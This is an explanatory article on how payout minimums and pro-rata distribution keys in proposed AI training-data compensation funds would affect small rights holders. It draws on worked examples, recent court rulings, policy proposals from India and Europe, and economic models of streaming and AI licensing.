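# How minimum thresholds and pro-rata pools for AI training data affect small rights holders and what models learn

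## How a pool for training data is divided, and what counts as a minimum

Generative AI models learn from large amounts of text, images, music and code. People made most of that material, but few of them have been paid for its use in training. Some proposals would pay them from a shared fund, usually called a pro-rata pool. AI developers would pay into the fund, and an administrator would divide the money among the owners of the works in proportion to some measure of use. These schemes often set a minimum size, below which a claimant gets nothing.

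A few large holders (the head) own a large share of creative work, and a very large number of others (the long tail) own a little each. A minimum could exclude the tail from payment and shift its money to the head. If small owners' work then dropped out of the licensed supply, models might also learn from a narrower range of material. No large pool for AI training has run long enough to show whether either effect occurs, so most of the evidence comes from streaming payouts, older copyright funds, licensing deals, and experiments in which researchers remove some of a model's training data and measure what the model loses.

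### Training data and its owners

Training data is the set of examples from which a model learns. A new neural network starts with random numbers as its weights, the parameters that turn an input into an output. As the U.S. Copyright Office explains in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), developers then repeatedly expose the network to examples, measure how well it does, and adjust the weights to improve the result. They must first copy the examples, and copyright lets an owner control copying.

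Almost everything on the web has an owner, including hotel reviews and forum posts, because copyright begins as soon as someone writes or records something. The rights holder, meaning whoever can license the work, is often a publisher, record label or platform rather than the person who made it, so that person may receive none of the money paid to the rights holder. For much of the text on the web, nobody can find the owner.

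The Copyright Office received more than 10,000 comments when it asked for views on copyright and AI, and the commenters disagreed about payment. The venture capital firm a16z argued that anything more than a negligible payment to each owner would cost developers tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Meta thought the fair royalty for any single work would be tiny. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, feared that only the largest companies could afford the total bill and that creators would still earn almost nothing. The Authors Guild replied that firms spending billions on computing power can hardly claim they can't afford to pay for books. ASCAP, an American music collecting society, replied that concern about paying too little doesn't justify paying nothing.

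These positions conflict less than they seem to, because even a very large sum gives a small typical payment when it is split among a very large number of owners, and small payments are the ones that fall below minimums.

Some commenters also expected small owners to lose out before any pool was set up. CCIA, a technology trade association, predicted that developers would not make the effort to license less prominent creators and would end up with data mostly from the largest holders. CCIA was arguing against a licensing requirement, so it had a reason to present licensing as harmful. But the Graphic Artists Guild, which wants licences, made much the same complaint about illustrators competing with stock image agencies. Many commenters favoured a collective management organisation as the remedy. Such a body licenses many owners' works together and shares out the money, which requires someone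 to decide how to divide it.

### The law in late 2026

Whether developers owe anything depends on the country. In the United States, it depends on fair use, a defence that permits some copying without permission or payment. In June 2025, two federal judges in California sided with Anthropic and Meta in suits over training on books, though each ruling was tied to the facts of its case, as EconoTimes noted in *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. The judge in the Anthropic case treated the company's stored library of pirated copies separately, and that part of the case ended in a $1.5 billion settlement.

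On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the startup Ross Intelligence. Ross had built a legal search tool to rival Westlaw, using material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short editorial summaries of points of law. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* called it the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, Law360 reported in *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, so it is unclear how much weight the ruling will carry in cases about chatbots.

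The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft may bring more clarity. Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan has been asked to decide the fair use question without a trial and has received 56 outside briefs, according to Tech Policy Press' *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026). OpenAI argues that its models learn from works and do not reproduce them. The publishers call the training unlicensed copying that yields competing products. The Copyright Alliance (2026), a rights holders' group, argues in its brief that a working market in training licences already exists, which would make the unpaid fees a real loss.

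In the European Union, a 2019 directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has expressly reserved the right, for instance in a machine-readable notice. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect those reservations. This is an opt-out rule. An opt-in rule would require developers to get permission first, as American law would for any training that falls outside fair use.

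A third design is the statutory licence, sometimes called a levy, under which the law lets developers use works without asking and sets what they must pay. An Indian government committee has proposed one, and some European proposals also involve payment fixed by law. The Delhi High Court, however, leaned towards requiring no payment when it refused the news agency ANI an interim order against OpenAI on 24 July 2026. According to *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment*, by the Indian law practice Intepat, the court found that storing articles for training is reproduction but, on the facts so far, counts as fair dealing, India's narrower counterpart to fair use. The court's reasons were that ANI's articles were free to read online, the training copies stayed inside a closed system, and ANI offered no evidence of lost subscribers. A freelance writer with one website would find it even harder to produce such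 evidence.

The judge added that building a language model would be "economically unviable" if it needed licences from multiple sources. In *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, Thyagarajan contrasts this view with the committee's plan for compulsory royalties. The findings are provisional. Mishra (2026) reports in *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* that ANI appealed and the court listed the next hearing for 5 December 2026.

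### The formula and the four kinds of minimum

The arithmetic of a pro-rata pool fits on one line:

payment = pool × own quantity ÷ total quantity

A pro-rata pool is divided in proportion to a quantity called the distribution key. The key might be the number of works a claimant owns, the number of words in them, how often people streamed them, how often an AI product retrieved them to answer a question, or an estimate of how much they improved the model. Whatever the key, anyone with a quantity above zero gets something, so proportional division alone pays small holders small amounts but doesn't exclude them.

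Exclusion comes from the rules applied alongside the formula. A usage minimum disqualifies works below some level of use, as when Spotify pays nothing for tracks with fewer than 1,000 streams in a year. An eligibility rule requires a formal qualification. For example, the Anthropic settlement covered only books with a timely copyright registration, which self-published authors often lack. A payout minimum withholds payment until a balance reaches a set amount, such as $50. Some payout minimums only delay payment while others cancel it, and this difference matters more to a small rights holder than the size of the minimum.

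The last kind of minimum is unwritten, and it applies even where no pool exists. Every licence takes time to negotiate, and a developer will not spend $2,000 on legal work to license a catalogue worth $200, so very small deals are not made. Claimants face a similar barrier, since an owner who expects $14 may not spend an evening on the forms.

The distribution key can also exclude people. If it is based on retrievals, a work that no AI product ever looks up earns nothing, even if the model learned from it and the scheme has no minimum.

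### A worked example

Suppose one million rights holders share a pool of $100 million, and each owns one million works divided by their rank by size. The largest owns a million works, the second half a million, and the millionth one. Together they own about 14.4 million works. If the pool is divided by number of works, each work earns about $6.95.

The largest holder receives $6.9 million, and the top 100 together receive about 36% of the pool. The median holder, with two works, gets about $14, and every holder gets something.

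Adding a rule that cancels any payment under $50 and shares the money among the remaining holders would exclude everyone with seven works or fewer. This group includes about 861,000 holders, or 86% of the total, but owns only about 14% of the works. Their $13.7 million would be redistributed in proportion, raising every remaining payment by about 16% and bringing the top 100 holders' share to about 42%. Because all remaining payments rise at the same rate, the rule does not favour the very largest holders over other large ones, though holders with more works receive more of the redistributed money.

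Small drafting details change the result. If the minimum only delays payment and the pool pays out every year, the median holder waits four years for a first payment but forfeits nothing. If the administrator applies the $50 minimum again after sharing out the forfeited money, about 20,000 more holders clear it. A pool of $1 billion with the same minimum would exclude no one, because even the owner of a single work would be due $69. An equal split would give each holder $100. If there were no minimum but claiming took $20 worth of effort, about 65% of holders would be better off not claiming.

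The one-over-rank shape is an assumption. Holdings in many creative markets are roughly this lopsided, but nobody has measured the ownership of training data well enough to say how steep the curve is, and the answer depends heavily on it. The same pool and the same $50 minimum give very different results if holdings fall more gently or more sharply:

| Holdings fall as | Top 100's share before | Median payment | Holders removed | Works they own | Top 100's share after |
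|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ÷ square root of rank | 0.9% | $71 | none | none | 0.9% |
| 1 ÷ rank | 36% | $14 | 86% | 14% | 42% |
| 1 ÷ rank to the power 1.5 | 92% | $0.11 | 99% | 0.8% | 93% |

In the most unequal case, the minimum excludes almost all rights holders but redistributes almost no money, because their combined share was already tiny. The number of holders excluded is therefore a poor guide to how much a minimum benefits the largest ones.

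### Why have a minimum at all

The simplest reason for a minimum is the cost of making payments. If each transfer costs $5, including the bank fee and tax paperwork, cutting 861,000 holders from the example saves $4.3 million but deprives them of $13.7 million. That cost would justify a minimum of about $5, and nobody in the example is owed less than that. A $50 minimum would be justified only if each payment cost much more to process, and checking who owns what could well cost enough.

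Pools also set minimums to limit fraud. A pool that pays a million strangers gives each of them a chance to claim someone else's work. A minimum makes many small false claims unprofitable, though a large one can still be profitable.

Where the key counts works or words, anyone with a text generator can claim a share of the pool by producing junk. Ten thousand machine-written stories would earn about $69,000 at the example's rate. A $50 payout minimum would not prevent this, because the junk producer would be far above it, while an honest owner of two stories would fall below it. A usage minimum applied to each work would exclude unread junk, but also honest work that nobody reads. If the key already counts use, unused junk earns nothing, so the argument for a further minimum is weak unless the junk producer also fakes the use.

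### What becomes of an unpaid work

When a scheme pays an owner nothing, one of three things happens to the work: the developer trains on it anyway, the developer never acquires it, or the owner withdraws it.

The legal rule largely determines whether small owners' work is used without payment or left out. Under fair use, or a statutory licence with a minimum, their work is used unpaid because the developer has the right to use everything, and the minimum only affects who gets the money. Under opt-in, work is left out unless someone thinks it is worth asking for. But if an owner has signed up with a collecting body and falls short of its payout minimum, the work is used unpaid because the owner has already given permission. Under opt-out, work is used unpaid unless its owner objects, in which case it is withdrawn.

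Owners can also withdraw without the law's help, by blocking crawlers, requiring a login or ceasing to publish. Site owners traditionally list what crawlers should avoid in a file named robots.txt, but in December 2025 Judge Stein held that ignoring this file does not break the American law against circumventing access controls. He compared it to a "keep off the grass" sign, MLex (2025) reported. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, cite an industry estimate that 30% of scrapes violate such instructions. Some of what owners believe they have withdrawn is therefore still in use, and removing a page does not change a model that has already learned from it.

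What a model learns changes only when developers leave work out or owners withdraw it. Using work without paying for it doesn't change the training set, though it may reduce the owner's income and perhaps, later, their willingness to publish. In the worked example, a statutory licence with a $50 minimum leaves coverage, the share of existing works a model may train on, at 100%. An opt-in market in which developers ignore all owners whose work is worth less than $50 reduces coverage to 86%. The missing 14% belongs to 861,000 owners, and what a model loses without it depends on how closely their work resembles that of the other 139,000.

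## What the proposed payment schemes say about small claimants

The main proposals for paying creators out of a shared AI fund do not specify a minimum payment. Several would still exclude small claimants, because they would pay only people who register their works or go through a collecting body. Most also leave open how the money would be divided, so nobody can yet work out what a photographer with forty pictures would get.

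### India's mandatory licence

The most detailed government plan comes from India. In December 2025, a committee set up by the country's industry department published a working paper called *One Nation One License One Payment*. Under the plan, developers could train on any copyrighted work they can lawfully access in return for a royalty, and owners could not opt out. The committee rejected both a free exception and ordinary voluntary licensing, according to the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025). It opposed a free exception partly because this would leave smaller creators in particular with little control or pay, according to BestMediaInfo's *Govt AI panel backs blanket copyright license and royalties for GenAI training*.

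Once a developer earned money from an AI product, it would owe a percentage of its annual worldwide revenue for both past and future training. A committee made up mostly of government nominees would set the rate. The Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation's *Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright* objects that the plan has no revenue floor, so a start-up would owe royalties on its first rupee of sales. India's electronics ministry had suggested a floor, which would exempt small developers from paying but has little to do with small creators.

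A new central body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT), would collect the money and divide it among classes of work, such as music, film and text, in proportion to how much of each class developers report using. An organisation for each class would then divide that class's share among the people who have registered works with it.

People who belong to no collecting society can also register, which matters for small claimants. But *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments* (Aggarwal, 2026) notes that an unregistered work earns nothing. Indian law sets a low bar for copyright, so a wedding photographer may own thousands of protected works without ever thinking of them as property. How many such people the rule excludes would depend on how hard it is to register.

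The committee did not settle how to divide the money within each class. One option is to split it pro rata among registrants, and another is to pay by assessed value, based on factors such as web traffic, past licensing, citations, awards and social media engagement. Aggarwal describes high, medium and low value categories that could reflect market share and viewership.

The choice would make a large difference to small rights holders. Suppose a class has a million registered works and $10 million to share. An equal split pays $10 per work. Now suppose 5% of the works are in the high category, 15% in the medium and 80% in the low, and the categories are paid in the ratio 10 to 3 to 1. A high-category work would then earn about $57 and a low-category work about $5.70. Every work would still be paid, but the low-category works would each earn over 40% less than under an equal split. If the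 organisation also did not send payments below $10, an owner with one low-category work would no longer be paid.

CRCAT's member organisations would make the final decision on valuation by simple majority, according to LiveLaw's *The Flaws In India's Approach To Copyright Reform For AI*. Registered non-members could receive money but not vote. The Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation expects larger members to favour rules that suit them. It also doubts that popularity indicates usefulness in training, since a model may learn very little from a page with heavy traffic.

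Registrants would not have to prove that a developer used their work. This helps small creators, who have no way to prove it. It also leaves the pool open to machine-written junk, which the Centre argues no existing system could filter out at a reasonable cost. If the Centre is right, the organisations would soon have a reason to add a minimum threshold, which the plan now lacks.

Because the royalty is a share of revenue, a developer that pays it can use any additional Indian work at no extra charge, so the royalty gives it no reason to skip small owners. Coverage is at risk if firms avoid the scheme altogether. The Centre argues that Indian copyright law reaches only copying done in India, so a company could train elsewhere and still sell its product to Indians. It also warns that a charge on worldwide revenue could discourage firms from training on Indian data, which would leave India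 underrepresented in what models produce. That would affect large Indian publishers as well as small ones.

The plan has stalled. The committee had promised a second paper by February 2026 but still had not prepared it in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). Scaria explains that the second paper was due to deal mainly with who owns AI outputs, so it might not have settled the distribution key anyway. The Delhi High Court's July ruling also makes the plan's legal basis less certain, because if training counts as fair dealing, developers have no infringement to pay for.

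### European levies on AI sales

In Europe, the newest proposals charge companies for selling AI services and leave training free. *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), from Open Future, a think tank that works on open access to knowledge, follows a call earlier in the year by the French developer Mistral for a European content levy. It proposes that companies selling access to AI models in the EU pay a percentage of their revenue from those sales into a single fund. They would owe it wherever they were based or trained the model, which would close the gap in the Indian plan. Open Future consulted Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, but says the proposal is its own.

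In exchange, owners would lose the right to opt publicly available work out of training. They could still exclude work by putting it behind a paywall or other access control, and they could sell licences for it. They could also keep charging for retrieval. France Digitale, an association of French start-ups, has proposed a similar distinction between open and closed content.

Most of the fund would go to creators and other rights holders through collective management organisations, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. A significant fixed share would go to libraries, archives, museums, open knowledge projects and public service media. Creators could not waive their claim, so a publisher could not make an author sign it away. Open Future has not decided the percentages.

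The guaranteed share protects authors from publishers and performers from record labels, but it does not protect obscure authors from famous ones, because both draw on the same share. An obscure author's payment would depend on the collecting body's own distribution rules, including any payout minimum.

Earlier in the year, Open Future's Paul Keller had argued in Bot Populi that a levy paid only through copyright bodies would exclude the contributors with the weakest market position. Much of what models learn comes from people who expected no money for it, and tracing it back to them would cost too much. Keller proposes funding institutions that keep knowledge freely available. The November plan does this with the fixed share, but sends most of the money through collecting bodies. Someone who spent ten years answering questions on a forum would not be paid and would benefit only indirectly,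 for instance from a better-funded library. *Beyond AI and copyright*, Open Future's 2025 forerunner to the plan, also proposed spending part of the levy on publicly run AI systems.

Martin Senftleben, a copyright scholar in Amsterdam, also wants to leave training free and charge for the finished product. *Win-Win* proposes that all providers of systems able to produce literary or artistic work, local or foreign, should pay on the same terms. Part of the argument is that the EU's opt-outs and transparency rules may reduce the place of European culture in training data, and so in AI output. In earlier writing, Senftleben suggested that collecting societies could spend levy money on social and cultural funds for human creators. Such a fund can award a grant to a struggling poet whose pro-rata share would be a few cents, but it can also reject the poet's application.

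The European Commission has not chosen among these designs. Its 2026 call for evidence, which Open Future quotes, aims to improve creators' pay and give AI developers easier access to protected works. A briefing published by the European Parliament (2025) proposes judging the options mainly by their effect on consumers, because users end up paying most of any royalty. These goals do not determine how to divide the money between large and small rights holders. In Britain, the University of Southampton has proposed combining a compulsory licence with a "creative sovereignty trust", disclosure of training data and an audit body.

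### How small the payments might be

The most common objection to these funds is that individual payments would be too small to matter. The American copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson has argued that the payments would probably be very modest and would do little to support authors and artists. Pasquale and Sun (2024) answer this objection with figures in *Consent and Compensation*.

Pasquale and Sun use the example of Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 copyrighted e-books that several companies used for training. A one-time levy of $5 million, divided equally, would pay at least $25 per book. A levy of $50 million would pay $250, and Microsoft could have covered it with less than a thousandth of its 2023 profit. They add that many companies would pay, perhaps every year, and that the sum could grow with the industry. In another of their examples, a company with $10 billion in revenue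 pays 5%, or $500 million.

The number of claimants matters as much as the size of the levy. $500 million divided among the books in Books3 alone would come to $2,500 per book. If the owners of a billion web pages could claim as well, each work would earn about 50 cents. Books are a favourable case for the reply to Samuelson because there are relatively few of them and each takes a long time to write. With the $25 payment, an author with one book would fall short of a $50 payout minimum, while an author with two would just reach it.

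Pasquale and Sun suggest paying the same amount for each work within a category, mainly because this is easy to administer. They expect publishers of long or authoritative books to ask for more, and they leave the payout rules to future work. They would support a levy even if it barely raised most creators' incomes, because it would take money from companies that had used the work without consent. That is a reason to charge the companies, but it doesn't establish any particular claim to the money for small creators.

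In the same proposal, Pasquale and Sun reduce what a developer owes by the percentage of works it has already licensed. This is safer for small owners than a discount equal to the money spent on licences. Suppose a developer would owe $100 million before any discount and has licensed 36% of the works it uses. Under the proposal, it pays $64 million, and each remaining work earns as much as it would have without the discount. If the discount instead matched licence spending, a developer that had paid the largest holders $80 million would owe only $20 million, and owners of the other 64% of works would receive less than a third of the original rate.

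The plan also lets owners opt out, but only after they document that the AI system produced infringing output. This test is harder for little-known creators to meet, because models most readily reproduce material that appears many times in their training data. An obscure essay may have helped train the model without ever appearing in its output in a form the author could recognise.

### Schemes that depend on agreement

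Farchy and Blain (2025) propose a voluntary marketplace where developers could find catalogues, get permission and pay in one place. Their economics report, *Remuneration for cultural content used by AI systems*, was written for the CSPLA, France's advisory council on copyright. Rights holders would propose annual prices at three levels, lowest for general-purpose models, higher for specialised cultural models, and highest for models whose output competes with human work.

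These levels set the price the developer pays but not each creator's share of the money. For dividing the money, Farchy and Blain see promise in methods that estimate how much each work contributed to a model or its output, though they consider these methods unworkable on large general models today.

They explain why separate deals favour large holders. Once OpenAI has an agreement with one well-known newspaper publisher in a European country, it has little reason to pay another for similar news, even if the second paper has a different editorial line. A marketplace would make the second paper cheaper to find and license, but nobody would have to buy from it, so the unwritten minimum for getting a deal would fall but not disappear. The US Copyright Office also found voluntary licensing most workable where developers can buy valuable material in bulk, as with popular music and stock photographs,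 or where a field has few owners. It noted that commercial firms are easier to find and negotiate with than individuals.

Farchy and Blain also report that press and music companies object to mandatory payment, complaining that uniform treatment lowers the value of the most sought-after content. If the total is fixed, any money that the most sought-after works lose under a flat rate goes to the others. This suggests that a statutory licence with a simple distribution key could be better for small holders than a free market, provided they can claim their share.

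The American RSL Collective, launched in 2025, tries to bring small websites into the market by contract. Its Really Simple Licensing standard lets site owners publish their terms in a form that crawlers can read. Owners can ask for a fee each time a crawler fetches a page or each time an AI product uses the page in an answer. The Collective offers to negotiate for all its members, much as ASCAP does for songwriters, and charges nothing to join. A blogger can post terms at almost no cost but earns nothing unless developers agree to pay. Even then, a fee per use brings in nothing for a page that no AI product uses.

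Copyright Clearance Center (2026), which sells businesses permission to use published texts, offers publishers a voluntary collective licence for AI training. The licence is non-exclusive, so publishers that join can still make direct deals, but a small publisher is less likely than a large one to have a direct deal to rely on.

For music, Gervais (2024) proposes a new right to payment that would belong first to the human creator, even where a publisher or label controls the copyright. AI platforms would have to track which works they use, and payments would be based on those records. This would strengthen a songwriter's position against a publisher, but a song would earn nothing when the tracking missed it.

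### Membership, monopoly and the power to refuse

Any collective scheme has to find the people it owes. The Takshashila Institution's *Takshashila Policy Advisory* (2026) argues that India's plan would require the state to verify the owners of billions of pieces of data, a burden it expects to make the scheme ineffective. Copyright Clearance Center's *Collective Management Bridging Copyright History and the AI Future* (2026), however, argues that collecting bodies exist because nobody can negotiate with every owner separately. Copyright Clearance Center is a licensing body and has an interest in that conclusion. Its paper argues strongly on how developers get permission but says less about the cost of paying the many owners who are each owed little. A worldwide survey of music collecting societies, which the Cyril Shroff Centre cites, found that royalties sometimes go unclaimed because identifying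 and paying the owner would cost too much relative to the sum due.

Incomplete membership of collecting bodies is another difficulty. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American policy institute, lists it first among the obstacles to collective licensing. Aggarwal expects India's unorganised cultural sector, where many creators have no access to a collecting body, to go unpaid while developers use its work. Letting non-members register would help only those who hear about it.

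An extended collective licence is meant to solve this by letting a collecting body license non-members' work unless they object. Spain drafted a decree to allow such licences for up to three years, but abandoned it after heavy criticism. According to Aggarwal, an informal survey there found that authors would rather keep their work out of AI training than be paid for it. We can't infer from an informal survey how most authors feel, but it does show that some object for reasons unrelated to the size of the payment.

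A single collecting body would also have great power over its members. CUTS, an Indian consumer group, raises competition concerns about the one-licence model in its *Comments on the DPIIT Working Paper on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright*. Aggarwal fears that well-organised media industries would negotiate higher rates for themselves within it. Several competing bodies would give creators a choice, but each would need its own staff and records, and those costs would take a larger share of small payments than of large ones. The Indian plan would let courts review the royalty rate, which protects rights holders as a group against a low total but does little for a small claimant who objects to how the money is divided.

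Business Standard's *India's Bold Proposal on AI & Copyright* reports that creators fear a mandatory licence would take away their control of premium content and undervalue it. Such a licence removes the right to refuse, which a newspaper group can use to bargain for a higher price. A hobbyist would lose little money, because refusing rarely brings a better offer, but the right matters a great deal to someone who simply doesn't want to take part. Open Future replies that owners can still control access. That works for a newspaper with subscribers, but an illustrator who needs strangers to see a portfolio cannot easily put it behind a login.

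An opt-out within a paid scheme would partly answer this objection. The Cyril Shroff Centre expects fewer owners to use it than use the EU's present opt-out, because they would give up royalties by leaving. But owners would have little reason to stay for royalties of only a few cents.

Requiring full permission also has a drawback for small creators. Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* describes a Dutch model whose makers use nothing without a licence, and calls the arrangement a levy by contract. It argues that the large commercial developers, whose revenue would make such a system worth running, would never join voluntarily. A small creator may have to choose between keeping a right to refuse, which brings in no money, and accepting a right to very small payments.

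The table compares the proposals by what they would mean for small claimants.

| Proposal | Stated minimum payment | What could exclude small claimants in practice | What protects them |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's working paper | None reported | Unregistered works earn nothing | Non-members can register, with no proof of use |
| Open Future | None stated | Creators' money goes through collecting bodies | Reserved share for authors and performers; claim cannot be waived |
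| Pasquale and Sun | None stated | Payout rules still to come | Equal payment per work suggested |
| Senftleben | None stated | Collecting societies' rules | Possible social and cultural funds |
| Farchy and Blain | None stated | Developers choose which catalogues to buy | A shared marketplace makes small catalogues easier to find |
| Gervais | None stated | Works that tracking misses earn nothing | The right belongs to the human creator |
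| RSL Collective | None to join | No income without a paying developer | Free membership and joint negotiation |

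## What economic models predict

Economists can predict the effects of different distribution keys by modeling a simplified market. They assume how creators, customers and platforms respond to money, then solve for the outcome. The most relevant models cover music streaming, copyright rules for AI, and platforms that sell both human and AI-made work. Some contradict the view that proportional division hurts small creators, but all rest on assumptions that may not hold for a training pool.

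### Dividing by play or by subscriber

Most large streaming services divide their subscription money pro rata, by number of plays. The main alternative, user-centric division, splits each subscriber's fee only among the artists that subscriber played.

Suppose two subscribers pay $10 each. One plays a star 90 times, and the other plays a niche artist 10 times. Pro-rata pays the star $18 and the niche artist $2. User-centric division pays each of them $10. Under pro-rata, $8 of the second subscriber's fee goes to an artist that subscriber never played.

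Each artist in this example has exactly one fan, so the star earns more because its fan listens more. If the niche artist's fan had played 90 tracks and the star's fan 10, pro-rata would have paid the niche artist $18. Pro-rata therefore hurts small artists only where their fans listen less than other subscribers do. Finding out how often that happens requires payout data.

Fairness alone doesn't settle which rule is better. *Revenue Sharing at Music Streaming Platforms* (Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero, 2025) derives both rules from axioms, which are conditions that a reasonable division should meet. In the example, pro-rata makes every play worth 20 cents, while user-centric division gives every subscriber the same influence over payouts, $10 each, so a play by the heavy listener is worth 11 cents and a play by the light listener $1. When people listen by different amounts, no rule can equalise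 both the value of each play and the influence of each subscriber. The paper also derives a family of compromises between the two rules. A rule halfway between them would pay the star $14 and the niche artist $6.

The choice also affects fraud. Suppose a cheat opens a third account for $10 and plays their own track 900 times. Spotify says it passes on about two-thirds of its music revenue, according to the Fuqua School of Business's *How Should Music Streaming Services Pay Artists?*. At that rate, $20 of the $30 in fees would go to artists. Pro-rata division would pay the cheat $18, for a profit of $8. User-centric division would pay $6.67, for a loss of $3.33. A service that divides money by subscriber therefore has less need for a minimum to deter fake plays.

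An AI developer could apply user-centric division to retrieval, where it can record which pages its product fetched for each customer. Training leaves no such record, because every answer draws on weights that all the training data helped to set. To split a customer's fee among the works behind an answer, the developer would have to estimate how much each work contributed.

### When artists can leave

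Alaei, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Revenue-Sharing Allocation Strategies for Two-Sided Media Platforms*, compared the two rules in a market where artists and listeners can leave the platform. They had expected to prove that pro-rata is bad for small artists, according to the Fuqua School of Business. With a fixed set of artists, they found that pro-rata does benefit superstars at the expense of niche artists. The result changed when artists could also sell directly to fans at the best price they could get, and listeners could subscribe, buy direct, or do both.

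A variation on the earlier example shows why. One subscriber plays the star 90 times, and the other plays the star 5 times and the niche artist 5 times. Pro-rata pays the star $19 and the niche artist $1, while user-centric division pays them $15 and $5. If the star could earn $17 by selling directly to the same two people, the star would leave under user-centric division. If the second subscriber then cancelled, because the niche artist alone isn't worth $10 a month, the niche artist would earn nothing from the service. Under pro-rata, the star would stay and the niche artist would keep the $1.

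A service can keep an artist only by paying at least what the artist could earn alone, so the better way to divide revenue depends on who listens to the stars. If stars are most popular with heavy listeners, pro-rata pays them more and keeps them on the service, while a service using user-centric division might not survive. If stars are most popular with light listeners, user-centric division may be the better choice, although pro-rata still works in some of these cases. Niche artists can benefit indirectly from pro-rata, because heavy listeners who subscribe for the stars may also come across less famous music.

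The indirect benefit depends on whether the star could earn enough alone to leave. If the star in the example could earn only $12 alone, it would stay under either rule, and the niche artist would lose $4 under pro-rata.

Alaei and colleagues also let the service choose which artists to include. Finding the most profitable set exactly is computationally intractable, but their algorithm finds a set whose profit is within one artist's revenue of the maximum. A service that chose this way would not necessarily drop its smallest artists. An artist with few fans and no good alternative costs little to keep, while a mid-sized artist with a loyal following may cost more than they bring in. A fixed minimum does not account for this difference.

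For AI training, the case for pro-rata depends largely on whether owners can refuse to take part. Under India's proposed mandatory licence nobody could leave, so the pool would not have to pay large owners extra to stay. Pro-rata would not be needed to keep stars, and the relevant finding would be the one for a fixed set of artists. In a voluntary pool, a large publisher can leave and negotiate its own deal, so the pool might need a distribution key that favours large publishers to keep them. Small members would gain from this only if the large publishers' presence brought in developers who would otherwise stay away.

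### How much missing works matter

When an artist leaves a streaming service, subscribers lose that artist's music. When an owner's work stays out of a training set, everyone who uses the model may get slightly worse answers. Peukert (2025), in *The economics of copyright and AI*, a study for the European Parliament, puts this effect into a formula:

value of AI = stock of works × σ^γ × μ^m

Value here is the most that any user would pay. Coverage, σ, is the share of existing works that developers may train on, and γ sets how sharply value falls as coverage falls. Freshness, μ, is the flow of new works divided by the flow needed to keep the collection up to date, capped at 1. The exponent m sets how strongly value depends on freshness.

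In the earlier worked example, developers would leave out 14% of works if they ignored every owner whose work was worth less than $50. With γ at 1.5, the coverage factor is 0.86 to the power 1.5, or about 0.80, so AI loses 20% of its value. Peukert's own calibration sets γ at 2.88, which raises the loss to 35%.

The combined benefit to users, AI firms and creators falls by a larger percentage than the value does. In this model, it grows with the square of the value, because a better product attracts more users and is worth more to each of them. The table shows what leaving out 14% of works would do at several values of γ if the royalty rate and freshness stayed the same.

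| γ | Fall in AI's value | Fall in combined benefit, before the cost of new works |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 14% |
| 1 | 14% | 26% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 36% |
| 2.88 | 35% | 58% |

A 58% loss from skipping owners who were each due less than $50 would be very large, but the evidence for 2.88 is indirect. Peukert derived it from research on LAION, a public dataset of captioned web images, using data on how the images are spread across clusters of similar content. Those data describe how uneven the collection is but don't measure how much worse a model becomes without some of the images, and the figure may not apply to text or music.

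Any γ above 1 also means that each additional 1% of works adds more value than the previous 1%. But Peukert's own review of the evidence finds that increasing the amount of data brings diminishing returns. The argument for a high γ is that selective gaps make the data less representative. This is plausible, but Peukert accepts that researchers poorly understand the link between data and value.

The formula also depends only on how many works are missing, not on which ones, and this is the model's most important omission for small rights holders. Under the formula, losing 14% of the collection has the same effect whether the missing works are near-identical stock photographs or everything written in a minority language.

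### Who gains under each legal rule

Peukert uses the formula in a simulated market for AI services, calibrated mainly on a survey of American users, to compare four legal rules. The total for each rule is the annual benefits to users, AI firms and creators, minus the costs of administration and of producing new works.

| Legal rule | Total benefit per year |
|---|---|
| Statutory licence | $98.8 billion |
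| Licensing market with equal bargaining power | $84.6 billion |
| Free use, no opt-out | $79.8 billion |
| Free use with an opt-out | $73.9 billion |

Free use does badly in the model because Peukert assumes that creators produce less when nobody pays them. Peukert takes the size of the drop, about 21%, from a study of uploads to the photography site Unsplash. At the default setting of m = 0.5, this drop lowers the value of AI by about 11%. The opt-out does even worse because it removes existing works without paying for new ones.

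Creators would rank the rules differently, because they net $32.2 billion a year in the licensing market and only $3 million under the statutory licence. The statutory licence pays them about $2.2 billion, but Peukert sets the royalty just high enough to cover the cost of the extra works needed to keep AI up to date. Compared with the licensing market, the statutory licence benefits users by nearly $42 billion and AI firms by about $1 billion, and saves more than $3.5 billion in administration. Subtracting the creators' loss leaves the $14.2 billion difference between the two totals.

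In the simulation, the licensing market does worse because its royalties are so high that they raise prices and put people off using AI. Developers skipping small owners has little effect, because Peukert's model assumes that rights holders respond very strongly to money. Only about 7 in 10,000 opted in when nobody was paying in the LAION research, but under the model's participation formula, a royalty of 3% of AI revenue would bring in more than 99%.

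That assumption favors licensing markets. Every owner in the model responds to the same royalty rate, so nobody stays out of the market because a $14 payment isn't worth the paperwork. If the licensing market missed 14% of works and nothing else changed, its total would fall from $84.6 billion to roughly $53 billion with γ at 1.5, and to roughly $35 billion with γ at 2.88. Either figure would move it from second place to last. The ranking therefore depends on the assumption that small owners take part.

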